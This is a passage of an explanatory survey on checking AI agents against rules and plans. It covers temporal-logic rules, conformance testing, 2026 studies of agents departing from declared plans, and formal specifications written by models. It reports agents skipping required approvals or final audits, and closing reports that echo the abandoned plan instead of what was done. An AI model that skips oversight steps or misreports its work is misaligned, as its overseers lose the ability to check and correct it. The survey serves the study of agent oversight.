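### Rules instead of a fixed sequence

The manager's requirement concerns only the order of two steps, and a reviewer can state it directly as "no payment before approval." *DECLARE*, by Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, presents a language of the same name for such rules, along with a prototype system for loosely structured work that ordinary workflow software handles badly. The language provides templates, and the user fills in the activities.

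Each template has an exact meaning in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a logic for statements about the order of events in a sequence that ends. Its main operators are X (at the next event), F (at some point from now on), G (at every event from now on) and U (until). Some versions add the past operators Y (at the previous event) and S (since). Because the trace is finite, an agent that must eventually notify the customer after paying has to do so by the last event. If the run could go on forever, the agent could always notify the customer later, so it would never have broken the rule at any point in the run.

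With ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", four rules for refunds that need approval look like this:

| Rule | DECLARE template | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No payment before approval | Precedence | (¬P U A) ∨ G ¬P |
| A new approval for each payment | Alternate precedence | G(P → Y(¬P S A)) |
| A notification at some point after each payment | Response | G(P → F N) |
| At most one payment | At most one | G(P → ¬X F P) |

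The first formula has two halves because a run can obey the rule in two ways. Either no payment occurs until an approval does, or no payment ever occurs. The run C, E, N, in which the shop turns down a claim, satisfies the second half. Compared with the fixed sequence, the same run would seem to lack two steps.

A computer can check such a rule by converting it into a small machine called a finite automaton, as Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*. For "no payment before approval", the machine has three states: waiting, approved and violated. It starts in waiting, where C and E leave it. From there, A would move it to approved, and P moves it to violated, where it stays. The run C, E, P, N therefore fails at its third event. The late approval fails at the same event, whatever weights are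 chosen. Because the machine reads one event at a time, software can also apply it to an unfinished run and block a step before it happens.

The table also shows how easily a rule can be too weak. The run C, E, A, P, P, N, in which the agent pays twice on one approval, satisfies the first rule but breaks the second and the fourth. The formulas use only the names of activities, so they can't express the €500 limit directly. The simplest solution is to give payments above €500 their own activity name. *AgentLTL* (2026), which adapts conformance checking to agents' tool calls, uses a richer logic whose rules can refer to the particular objects involved in a call.

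Rules suit flexible work because they allow whatever they don't mention. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) explains that a fixed model has to include every permitted sequence, and everything else counts as forbidden. If an agent looks at the order a second time before paying, C, E, A, C, P, N, this deviation gets the same penalty as a skipped approval. The rules would allow the second look. Agents often repeat a lookup, search somewhere else or go back to the customer with a question, and a model that listed all these possibilities would soon be unreadable. The same paper describes part of a ticket-booking process with four rules: customers pay at most once, payment leads to a ticket, nobody gets a ticket without paying, and nobody both gets a ticket and cancels.

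A fixed sequence is better when the work itself is fixed. Van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg (2009), in *Declarative workflows*, grant that conventional systems support structured processes well, and flexible systems tend to give users less guidance. A clerk or an agent who needs to know what to do next gets more help from five numbered steps than from four prohibitions. The choice is largely about readability, since Barbaro and colleagues show how to translate any safe and sound workflow net into an equivalent set of rules using only three templates. They also cite earlier research finding that neither form is easier to understand for every purpose.

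An agent can satisfy most rules by doing nothing. If it ignores every claim, for example, it never pays one without approval. A fair score therefore has to leave out rules that never came into play. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024) describes one such measure, the compliance rate, which compares the rules that a log satisfied with the rules that it activated. An €80 refund doesn't activate the approval rule, so the agent shouldn't get credit for satisfying it. Severity still has to be assessed separately, because an agent that obeys nine rules out of ten scores 90% whichever one it breaks. Some of the work in that review ranks rules by the sanctions attached to them.

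*ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of active obligations to AI agents. The researchers planted faults such as skipped steps, wrong branches and wrong ordering in a controlled set of procedures. Language models missed many of these faults, whether they judged only the final answer or read the whole trace. An explicit comparison of the active obligations with the recorded steps found and located every fault. The researchers had made this task easier by supplying correct versions of both the obligations and the steps, which left essentially only matching. When a language model had to extract the obligations and steps from text, the method kept much of its advantage but depended on careful calibration. The researchers say that the method does not guarantee compliance.

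### Conformance testing

If the manager has always answered within the hour, no recorded run shows what the agent does when the manager doesn't answer. Conformance testing creates that situation on purpose, normally with a stand-in for the payment system so that no real money moves.

The computer scientist Jan Tretmans developed an influential definition of passing such a test, called ioco, for input-output conformance. The tester controls the inputs, which for the refund agent are customers' claims and the manager's replies, and the agent controls the outputs, which are requests for approval, payments and messages. Silence also counts as an output, so a tester can fail an agent for doing nothing when it should act.

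The agent conforms if, after any sequence of inputs and outputs that the specification describes, it does only what the specification allows next. For every such sequence σ:

out(agent after σ) ⊆ out(specification after σ)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. Four tests of the refund agent might look like this:

| Situation | Allowed next | A failure |
|---|---|---|
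| A valid claim for €620 arrives | request for approval | payment |
| The agent has asked for approval and the manager hasn't replied | silence | payment |
| The manager refuses | message to the customer | payment |
| The manager approves | payment | silence |

The second test could expose an agent that waits a while, assumes consent and pays. Such an agent might have a perfect record until the manager goes on holiday. Testers can also try cases that haven't come up yet, such as a claim for €500.01 or a single claim for two broken lamps.

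The definition is lenient in two ways. If the specification allows the agent to notify customers by email or text message, an agent that always sends an email passes, because it doesn't have to use every option. And if the specification doesn't cover an input, such as a customer withdrawing the claim, ioco doesn't restrict what the agent does next, so an agent that pays anyway still conforms.

Testing from the outside can also miss skipped steps that a trace would show. An agent that never looks at the evidence will pass every test if all the test claims are genuine. To catch it, a tester has to send a claim with a photograph of an undamaged lamp. Conformance checking would reveal the missing evidence step (E) immediately, if the harness records that step.

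Tretmans's method generates tests from a specification. These tests never fail a system that conforms, and the complete set would catch any system that doesn't. But the complete set is usually infinite, so a tester can run only some of it. Agents built on language models are harder still to test because they may react differently to the same input. If an agent skips the approval in 1% of runs, independently each time, 100 repetitions of the right test still have a 37% chance of missing it. It takes about 300 repetitions to bring that chance below 5%.

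### A perfect score for the wrong procedure

All of these methods assume the written procedure is correct. If the agent wrote the mistaken per-item rule, its procedure for the two €300 lamps is C, E, P, N. Token replay and trace alignment then both give a fitness of 1.00 to a run that pays the €600 without approval. The approval rule never becomes active. A test generated from the procedure would use the two lamps as input and pass when the payment is made.

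An agent that asked the manager first, as the manager wanted, would produce the trace C, E, A, P, N. Trace alignment would report one unexpected step and a fitness of 0.89.

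## Do AI agents carry out the plans they write?

Agents often depart from their plans, and they are less likely to follow a longer plan from start to finish. How much this matters depends on which steps they drop.

Two large studies have measured the execution gap. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studied plans that agents wrote themselves, one for each task. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a general plan written by people and then varied it. The first study's agents are closer to the refund agent, which wrote its own procedure, but the second study's measurements are more reliable.

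### Plans that agents declare

Most agents work in a loop called ReAct (reasoning and acting), in which the model reads the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent that plans first usually runs the same loop with the plan added to the text the model reads, but nothing makes the model follow the plan.

Oota and colleagues tested this arrangement with three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of them among the strongest of 2026. They used four benchmarks:

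- ALFWorld: 134 household tasks in a simulated home
- Mind2Web: 1,341 tasks on websites
- WebArena: 204 further web tasks
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real software problems reported on GitHub

Before each task, the agent declared what kind of plan it would use and then wrote the plan. A predefined plan is a complete list of steps that the agent commits to following unchanged. A sequential plan goes one step at a time, and the agent may revise the rest as it learns more. A hierarchical plan divides the goal into subgoals and those into smaller tasks. A search plan sets out several alternative ways to reach the goal.

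A rule-based program then compared each plan with the recorded actions. It ignored text that wasn't an instruction and passed a run only if every remaining step occurred in the declared order. Extra actions between steps were allowed. In one ALFWorld run, the plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to visit two countertops to find the mug, which the check allows. Because a single missing step fails the whole run, this test is much stricter than the fitness scores used in conformance checking, which give partial credit.

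The figures below come from the paper's results table. They are the percentages of runs that kept the declared order, averaged over three repetitions:

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Average steps | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27 | 6.2 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 24 | 6.1 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 22 | 7.6 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
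| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 45 | 4.8 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 36 | 4.8 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 28 | 5.7 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25 | 4.6 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 24 | 4.8 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12 | 5.6 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 68 | 5.1 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |
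| WebArena | Qwen | 42 | 6.7 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 61 | 5.6 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 | 33 |

The paper reports these numbers inconsistently. Its abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. For WebArena, the text gives 65.6 to 69.1% and average plans of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but the table gives 42.2 to 67.9% and 5.1 to 6.7 steps. Some of the figures for the longest plans also come from very few runs.

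Much of the fall with plan length could come from the strictness of the check. If each step had a 77% chance of turning up in its place, however long the plan, about 31% of plans with four or five steps would survive intact, 18% of those with six or seven, and 10% of those with eight to ten. Qwen's results on Mind2Web almost exactly match these figures. So long plans can fail nearly every time even if the agent doesn't become less faithful as it goes along. On ALFWorld the fall is steeper than a constant rate would produce, but every run there had to end after 24 steps in the environment, which may have cut off some of the longer plans.

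A bigger problem is that the check sometimes marks an agent as failing when it did what it declared. A sequential plan allows the agent to revise later steps, but the program still requires all the original steps in their original order. DeepSeek declared a sequential plan for most ALFWorld tasks, so some of its apparent failures there were probably permitted revisions. Predefined plans are a cleaner test because the agent has ruled out changes. In the four combinations of model and benchmark for which the paper reports a reasonable number of predefined plans, agents kept the order in only 26 to 30% of those plans.

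Agents were least likely to follow the steps in order when the plan was hierarchical. They did so for fewer than one in four hierarchical plans on every benchmark with results broken down by plan type, and Gemma did so for 0.8% on ALFWorld. Hierarchical plans on ALFWorld were also about twice as long as sequential ones, so it is hard to tell whether the nested structure itself causes any trouble.

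Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs independently. The two agreed on 71% of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.35 is low. The program's agreement with each person was about as low, at 0.31 and 0.34. The researchers take this similarity as a sign that the program isn't systematically biased. But it could still be stricter than people are, and nobody checked it against people on the other three benchmarks. The percentages in the table are good enough to show that departures are common, but the program's verdict on any single run is weak evidence.

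### Making the plan direct the run

If a model tends to drift from a plan it has only read, software can track the plan instead. For each kind of plan, Oota and colleagues built an executor, a program that decides what the model works on next. The predefined executor gives the model the steps one at a time and never changes the list. The sequential executor gets a revised plan after each result. The hierarchical executor assigns subgoals to separate workers and combines their results. The search executor runs up to four candidate plans, each from a fresh start, and an AI judge picks the best run. In the refund example, a predefined executor would give the model the approval step before the payment step, whatever the model was inclined to do next.

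The paper's headline result is that this raised DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. The 0.92 came from the search executor, which had several attempts at each task and was chosen as the best of four executors after the results were in. When DeepSeek chose the kind of plan itself, it scored 0.72.

The researchers ran controls for the extra attempts. They let an agent without a plan try each task three times and had the same AI judge choose among the runs. They also counted how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded, which is the score a perfect judge would have achieved. The search executor averaged slightly more than three attempts per task on ALFWorld, so the comparison is roughly fair. These are the success rates on ALFWorld:

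| Method | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Plan added to the text | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Predefined executor | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Sequential executor | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Hierarchical executor | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Search executor | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Three attempts without a plan, AI judge picks | 0.53 | 0.66 | not run |
| Three attempts without a plan, any success counts | 0.60 | 0.76 | not run |

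Extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain for DeepSeek and about half of it for Qwen, or nearly all of Qwen's gain with a perfect judge. The advantage disappears on SWE-bench, where three plan-free attempts with a judge scored 0.41 for DeepSeek and 0.30 for Qwen, compared with 0.40 and 0.30 for the search executor. None of the controls gave the agent both a plan and three attempts, so they don't separate the value of having a plan from the value of enforcing it.

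The predefined executor comes closest to testing enforcement alone, because it makes one attempt and holds the agent to its list. Compared with a plan in the text, it added 0.08 for DeepSeek on ALFWorld and 0.01 for Qwen, but 0.36 for Gemma, which had done very badly without help. On WebArena, it lowered DeepSeek's score from 0.47 to 0.37. Holding an agent to a fixed plan therefore helps in some settings and hurts in others, and most of the headline gain must come from what the hierarchical and search executors do besides holding it to the plan. Both also call the model far more often.

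An executor that works through a plan in order may not finish it. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had 13.7 parts on average, and the agent completed about two of them. The hierarchical executor was still DeepSeek's most successful on that benchmark, scoring 0.44. The completion figures come from a single repetition, but they make it hard to argue that the executor succeeded because the agent carried out its plan.

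### Better plans and better results

In the ALFWorld runs, how good a plan looked before the work started barely predicted whether the work succeeded. An AI judge, Gemma-4-26B, scored the other two models' plans from 0 to 3 for coverage, feasibility and efficiency, without seeing what happened next. Across tasks, the correlation between this score and success was at most 0.18 for any kind of plan, so the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. Search plans had the highest success rates even though the judge gave them the lowest scores.

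These results come from one benchmark and one AI judge, and many of the scores were bunched near the top of the scale. DeepSeek's plans, for example, averaged between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. Scores that vary so little can't predict much, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that plan quality doesn't matter.

An experiment in *DCAS* (2026) suggests the opposite. A small coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, worked on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness throughout, and only the source of its plan changed. It solved 42.8% of the problems without a plan, about 48% with its own plan, 49.2% with a plan from a larger model in the same family, and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 wrote slightly less useful plans than Sonnet. A strong model's plan may contain part of the solution, such as the location of the bug, in which case the small model gets help with the problem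 as well as a procedure. Still, the plan clearly made a difference, and a judge's score for how sensible a plan looks may be a poor measure of it.

### Plans that people give to agents

Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan for fixing a bug. It should navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch by running tests. The researchers compared this standard plan with seven variations:

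- no plan
- no reproduction phase
- no validation phase
- extra phases for running the project's existing tests
- an extra phase for summarising the changes
- patching before reproduction
- the standard plan with a reminder every five steps

They scored each run on three measures. Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once:

phase compliance = planned phases that occur / planned phases

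Order compliance looks at where each phase first occurs. It takes the largest set of phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order:

order compliance = size of that set / planned phases

Phase fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention:

phase fidelity = planned phases / all phases in the plan or the run

The overall score is the geometric mean of phase compliance, order compliance and fidelity. In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts trying to reproduce the bug at step 1, navigating the code at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. All four planned phases occur, so phase compliance is 4/4. Navigation comes later than planned, but the other three phases are in order, so order compliance is 3/4. The agent adds no extra phases, so fidelity is 1.

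overall = ∛(1 × 0.75 × 1) ≈ 0.91

The same formulas give these scores for other runs:

| Run | Phases | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| The full plan, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The run with the late navigation scored 0.91 and failed to fix the bug. The last row shows a penalty for running the project's own tests, even though the researchers consider running them good practice. Because a phase only has to occur once to count, a trivial test earns the same credit for validation as a thorough one.

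The measurement is reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by phase without seeing the program's labels, and agreement among the two researchers and the program was 0.99 on Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters. Deciding whether an action is navigation or patching is easier than deciding whether a whole run followed a plan specific to its task, as Oota's raters had to do.

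#### What changed when the plan changed

With the standard plan, Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order but also took steps outside the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 took few steps outside the plan but skipped parts of it, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least.

According to the paper's summary, following the plan helped all the agents, but the detailed results are weaker. Successful runs had significantly higher compliance than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference could easily be chance. For GPT-5 mini, successful runs had lower compliance, though that difference was not significant either. GPT-5 mini's result makes sense because it followed the plan mainly on problems it was more likely to fail. Problem difficulty could distort any comparison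 of this kind in the same way.

Changing the plan gives better evidence because the problems stay the same. All four models solved fewer problems without a plan. The success rates of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fell only slightly, since these models went through most of the same phases by default. The two DeepSeek models mostly looked at the code and patched it. DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell substantially, although it had followed the plan least when it had one, so an agent can evidently benefit from a plan it follows badly.

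Agents generally did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. When the plan left out only the step of reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini tried to reproduce it less consistently than they did with no plan, and they solved fewer problems. The agents seem to have treated the missing phase as an instruction to skip it. This is worrying when agents write their own plans, because an accidental omission looks the same as a deliberate one. The finding is less clear for DeepSeek-R1. For unclear reasons, the shortened plan led it to produce badly formatted tool calls in 349 cases, and most of those runs failed before it mattered whether the model followed the plan.

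Reminders improved success for all four models. But only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably more closely, so reminders may work partly by bringing the agent back to the bug after a distraction. The researchers think reminders help because the original plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up in the text the model reads.

The researchers also tried SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose problems are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Overall compliance fell by 13% on average. The models solved so few of these problems that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model could solve with the standard plan, so the 13% is rough. Agents often kept searching and patching and never reached validation.

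### Newer models and real work

The models in the two main studies are dated or small, and there is less evidence on stronger ones. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) built LivePlan, software that monitors a run and can block a step. It checked for plan violations such as patching before finding the bug or submitting a patch without validating it. On SWE-bench Pro, it detected violations in 81% of DeepSeek-V3's runs, 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 2% of MiniMax-M2.5's. MiniMax-M2.5 was also by far the most successful of the three.

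That is encouraging, but a strong coding model may go through these phases because it was trained to, whatever the plan is. Following an unusual plan is harder. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 strong coding models on rules for how to do their work, and all 12 followed the rules less well when these went against the model's observed habits, by an average of about six percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 86% overall and 79% on the rules that opposed its habits. Most of the verdicts involved an AI judge. A shop's approval rule, or any other local requirement, may well go against a model's habits.

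*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, for ordinary work. In the 2,646 sessions with a recognisable plan, agents abandoned 28% of their stated steps on average. The true figure could be higher, because the study sorted all actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would appear to have kept its plan. It could also be lower, because a language model extracted the steps from the agents' text, and about a fifth of the steps it listed weren't really there.

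A developer who reads only the agent's closing report may not notice that the agent departed from its plan. These reports mentioned about 9% of the actions in a session. They tended to match the actions when the agent had followed its plan, but the further the agent had strayed, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan. The study's data don't explain why, but a model that still has the plan in its context when it writes the report might use the plan as an outline.

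*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports the most direct study of recent models, a small experiment with sixteen developers. Each developer reviewed two plans for new features in a bookmark manager, one in the coding agent's ordinary plan mode and one in Waypoint, a tool that displays a plan's assumptions and acceptance criteria and lets people comment on them. Half the developers used Claude Sonnet 5 and half used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents then implemented all 32 approved plans without supervision, and the researchers traced 51 requirements that the developers had added during review.

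The agents met 42 of the 51. They met 31 of 33 with Waypoint but only 11 of 18 in ordinary plan mode. Six of the seven they missed in plan mode were planned tests, final checks or delivery in small stages. One developer had asked the agent to finish by comparing its work with every requirement in the original request. The agent put this audit in its plan but never did it.

Waypoint tells the agent to attach evidence to each criterion it marks as complete, which could explain the better result. The numbers are small, though, and the developers asked for different things in the two conditions, so Felder and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a test of the tool.

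All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, including one in which the agent stopped after the server code and omitted the planned web and mobile changes.

### Is a departure a failure?

The best support for the view that departures from the plan are faults to prevent comes from experiments that changed the agent's behaviour. Reminders of the plan raised success rates. LivePlan's simplest version, which sent a prewritten message when the agent violated the plan or repeated itself aimlessly, raised them by two to six percentage points on SWE-bench Pro. The full version added more, but it also used advice from a stronger model, so some of that gain could have come from the stronger model's ideas.

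The other view is that a plan is a guess made before the work begins, and a competent worker departs from it when the facts turn out differently. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this view to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that people use plans as a resource rather than simply executing them. In the sessions they studied, how far the agent's actions departed from its plan was unrelated to whether the developer later changed its code. The odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.35, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. Developers also edit code for many reasons, and they can't correct a fault they haven't noticed.

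Liu and colleagues found more specific cases in which departing from the plan helped. When they told agents to patch before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway, which suited the way it worked. Each model also solved between 11 and 34 problems only when it had no plan, or between 4 and 16 after the researchers excluded problems on which results varied by chance. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test for the bug and then keep changing the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers caution that a model that gets the right patch without testing may have seen the answer in training. They conclude that compliance is useful as a warning signal but shouldn't be a target to maximise.

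A model can also follow procedure more strictly than another but show worse judgement. In *AgentLens* (2026), reviewers said GPT-5.5 better observed required formats, step boundaries and pauses for the user's confirmation, while Opus 4.7 better covered the purpose of the task. They faulted GPT-5.5 more often for marking work as done without having reproduced the failure.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the step is clear. Some steps help the agent finish the task. An agent that has already found the bug loses nothing by skipping the search for it, and neither does a refund agent that skips a second look at the order. Other steps, such as a manager's approval or a final audit, let somebody else control or check the work. Skipping one of these rarely changes the immediate result and may even make the agent faster.

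Nearly all the evidence that departures from the plan are harmless comes from measuring task success or later corrections, which would not reveal that an agent had skipped an approval on a valid refund. In ordinary plan mode, Felder's agents mostly dropped steps like this, and the feature tests passed every time.

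## Does a machine-written specification say what the person asked for?

A machine-written specification often doesn't say what the person asked for, even when it is in a formal language and a computer has proved that the program satisfies it, because the proof doesn't check the specification against the request. Several studies from 2026 measure how well machine-written specifications match requests. Most use small programming problems, because these come with test cases that show which answers are right.

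### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it rejects no correct result and complete if it rejects every wrong one. Let *R* be the set of input-output pairs that the person would accept, and *S* the set that the specification accepts:

sound: *R* ⊆ *S*

complete: *S* ⊆ *R*

A specification with both properties accepts exactly what the person wants.

Soundness resembles fitness, since a process model with perfect fitness allows everything in the log, and completeness resembles precision, since a precise model allows little else. A specification that accepts every result is sound but useless, like the flower model. One that accepts only the examples the person gave is complete, but it rejects the right answer to every other input, like a model that only lists the recorded traces.

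A log exists, even if it contains mistakes, but nobody has a full list of what a person wants. Lahiri points out that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct. Automatic checks therefore need a substitute for the user, usually test cases.

The two words don't have a standard meaning. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use them the other way round from Lahiri, whose usage is the one above. They also give an example in which a specification can go wrong about inputs as well as outputs. A formal specification usually has a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs for each. The task is to find where a number first occurs in a sorted list, counting positions from 0, and to return −1 if it is absent. Here are four faulty attempts:

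| What the specification requires | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Each number in the list is larger than the one before | It excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which is a valid sorted list |
| The list has the stated length | It allows 3, 2, 3, which isn't sorted |
| The output is a position in the list | It rejects −1 when the number is absent |
| The output is any position that holds the number | For 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it accepts position 3 instead of 1 |

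Excluding repeated numbers or −1 makes a specification unsound. Allowing unsorted lists or later positions makes it incomplete.

### Testing a specification with altered outputs

Lahiri describes a specification by GPT-4 for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. It had two conditions:

- every element of the result is in both *a* and *b*
- no element appears twice in the result

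Expert reviewers rated this specification as strong, but an empty list satisfies both conditions for any input because it has no elements that could break them. A program that always returned an empty list would pass verification.

The first condition works in only one direction. If *x* is in the result, then *x* must be in both lists, but an element of both lists doesn't have to be in the result. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" repairs it:

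for every *x*: *x* ∈ result ⇔ (*x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*)

A mechanical check can find this fault. It takes a test with a known right answer and confirms that the specification accepts that answer. It then alters the answer and looks at whether the specification rejects the altered version. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the check might go like this:

| Output | Original specification | Repaired specification |
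|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (right) | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 3, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

The original specification rejects two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness on this test is 0.5. The repaired one scores 1. The check doesn't need a program, so it can run before anyone writes the code. In the evaluation Lahiri describes, such checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones, all of which human reviewers had missed.

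The check depends on which tests the reviewer chooses. Suppose a reviewer takes a correct refund run, C, E, A, P, N, and deletes the approval. If the claim is for one chair at €620, the mistaken rule about the price of each item rejects the altered run, so it appears correct. If the claim is for two lamps at €300, the rule accepts the altered run, which reveals the fault. To find the fault, the reviewer has to think of testing a claim with more than one item.

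Some altered outputs may not be wrong either. The repaired specification also accepts 3, 2 as the common elements, and only the person who made the request knows whether the order matters. Some tools therefore ask users to confirm a few tests.

### Weak and misled specifications

An agent often writes a specification for code that already exists, and the code may be wrong. Suppose the shop's payment program has a bug and asks for approval only if a single item costs more than €500. A verifier would treat these three specifications differently:

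| Specification | Kind | Result for the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund above €500 has an approval | true to the request | fails |
| No refund exceeds what the customer paid | weak | passes |
| A refund has an approval exactly when one item costs more than €500 | misled | passes |

A faulty program can pass verification if its specification is weak, meaning it requires too little, or misled, meaning its author wrote it to match the faulty program. If someone later fixes the program, a misled specification will also cause verification to fail, so the correct program will look faulty.

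A wrong program should therefore fail verification against a good specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, used this to test three models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test used 1,403 short C programs that human contestants had written for 500 programming-contest problems, and 903 of the programs were wrong. Each model received the plain-language requirement and the code, with no hint about whether the code was correct. It then wrote a specification in ACSL, a formal language for C programs, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the program satisfied it.

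A failed proof could also mean that the specification was bad, so the researchers ran up to 40 contest tests on each wrong program with the specification switched on as a runtime check. They looked at whether it stopped the runs that produced wrong answers. These are the results for the 903 wrong programs:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 727 | 490 | 513 |
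| True to the requirement | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Failed verification but didn't match the requirement | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassifiable | 303 | 82 | 116 |

For each model, about a quarter of the wrong programs had a specification that the study judged faithful to the requirement. Specifications that passed wrong code were much less common, at about 7% of all attempts. Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models, though only narrowly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

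#### How reliable the labels are

The researchers compared the automatic labels with human judgements of 50 specifications per model. Cohen's kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57, which is moderate agreement. Agreement may not have been higher partly because the automatic rule is lenient. A specification that failed verification counted as true to the requirement if it stopped more than 40% of the runs with wrong answers. The rule ignored whether the specification also stopped runs with right answers, so an unsound specification could qualify.

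The rule for separating misled from weak specifications is also questionable. Taken literally, it would label a specification that exactly copies the program's wrong formula as weak, because that specification would never stop a run of the program. The human labels are better evidence, and they also show more misled specifications than weak ones: 19 to 6 in the sample for GPT-5.5, 14 to 11 for GPT-5.4-mini, and 15 to 10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

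#### Why the stronger model gained so little

GPT-5.5 wrote valid ACSL for 81% of the wrong programs, compared with 54% and 57% for the other two models. Excluding cases that couldn't be classified, though, all three models' specifications were faithful to the requirement about 55% of the time. Being better at the formal language doesn't help a model decide whether to follow the requirement or the code when they conflict.

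Some of this may be a measurement problem. GPT-5.5 tended to write elaborate specifications with extra definitions, which the runtime check often couldn't handle. In the sample of 50, people judged 15 of its specifications faithful to the requirement, but the automatic rule found only seven. GPT-5.5's real advantage may be larger than it looks. Even if all 303 unclassifiable specifications were faithful, about 40% of the wrong programs would still lack a faithful specification.

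Wang and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models notice conflicts between the requirement and the code. The programs averaged only 33 lines, and contest problems have unusually precise requirements. Larger programs and vaguer requests would probably be harder.

#### What repair rounds did

The researchers then tried a workflow in which the model first worked out the expected precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone. This barely changed the number of faithful specifications across the three models, which went from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Allowing up to three rounds of repair raised the number to 799, or 29%. In each round, the model received the verifier's result, and an AI judge decided whether to continue.

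The repair rounds helped GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but GPT-5.5 fell from 256 faithful specifications to 251. It did best after one round and then got worse. Repair can do harm because a proof can fail when either the specification or the program is wrong. If the program is wrong, the specification may already be good, and further changes can bring it closer to describing the bug. The judge could stop after a failed proof, but it couldn't reliably identify when to stop.

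#### Verification favours copying

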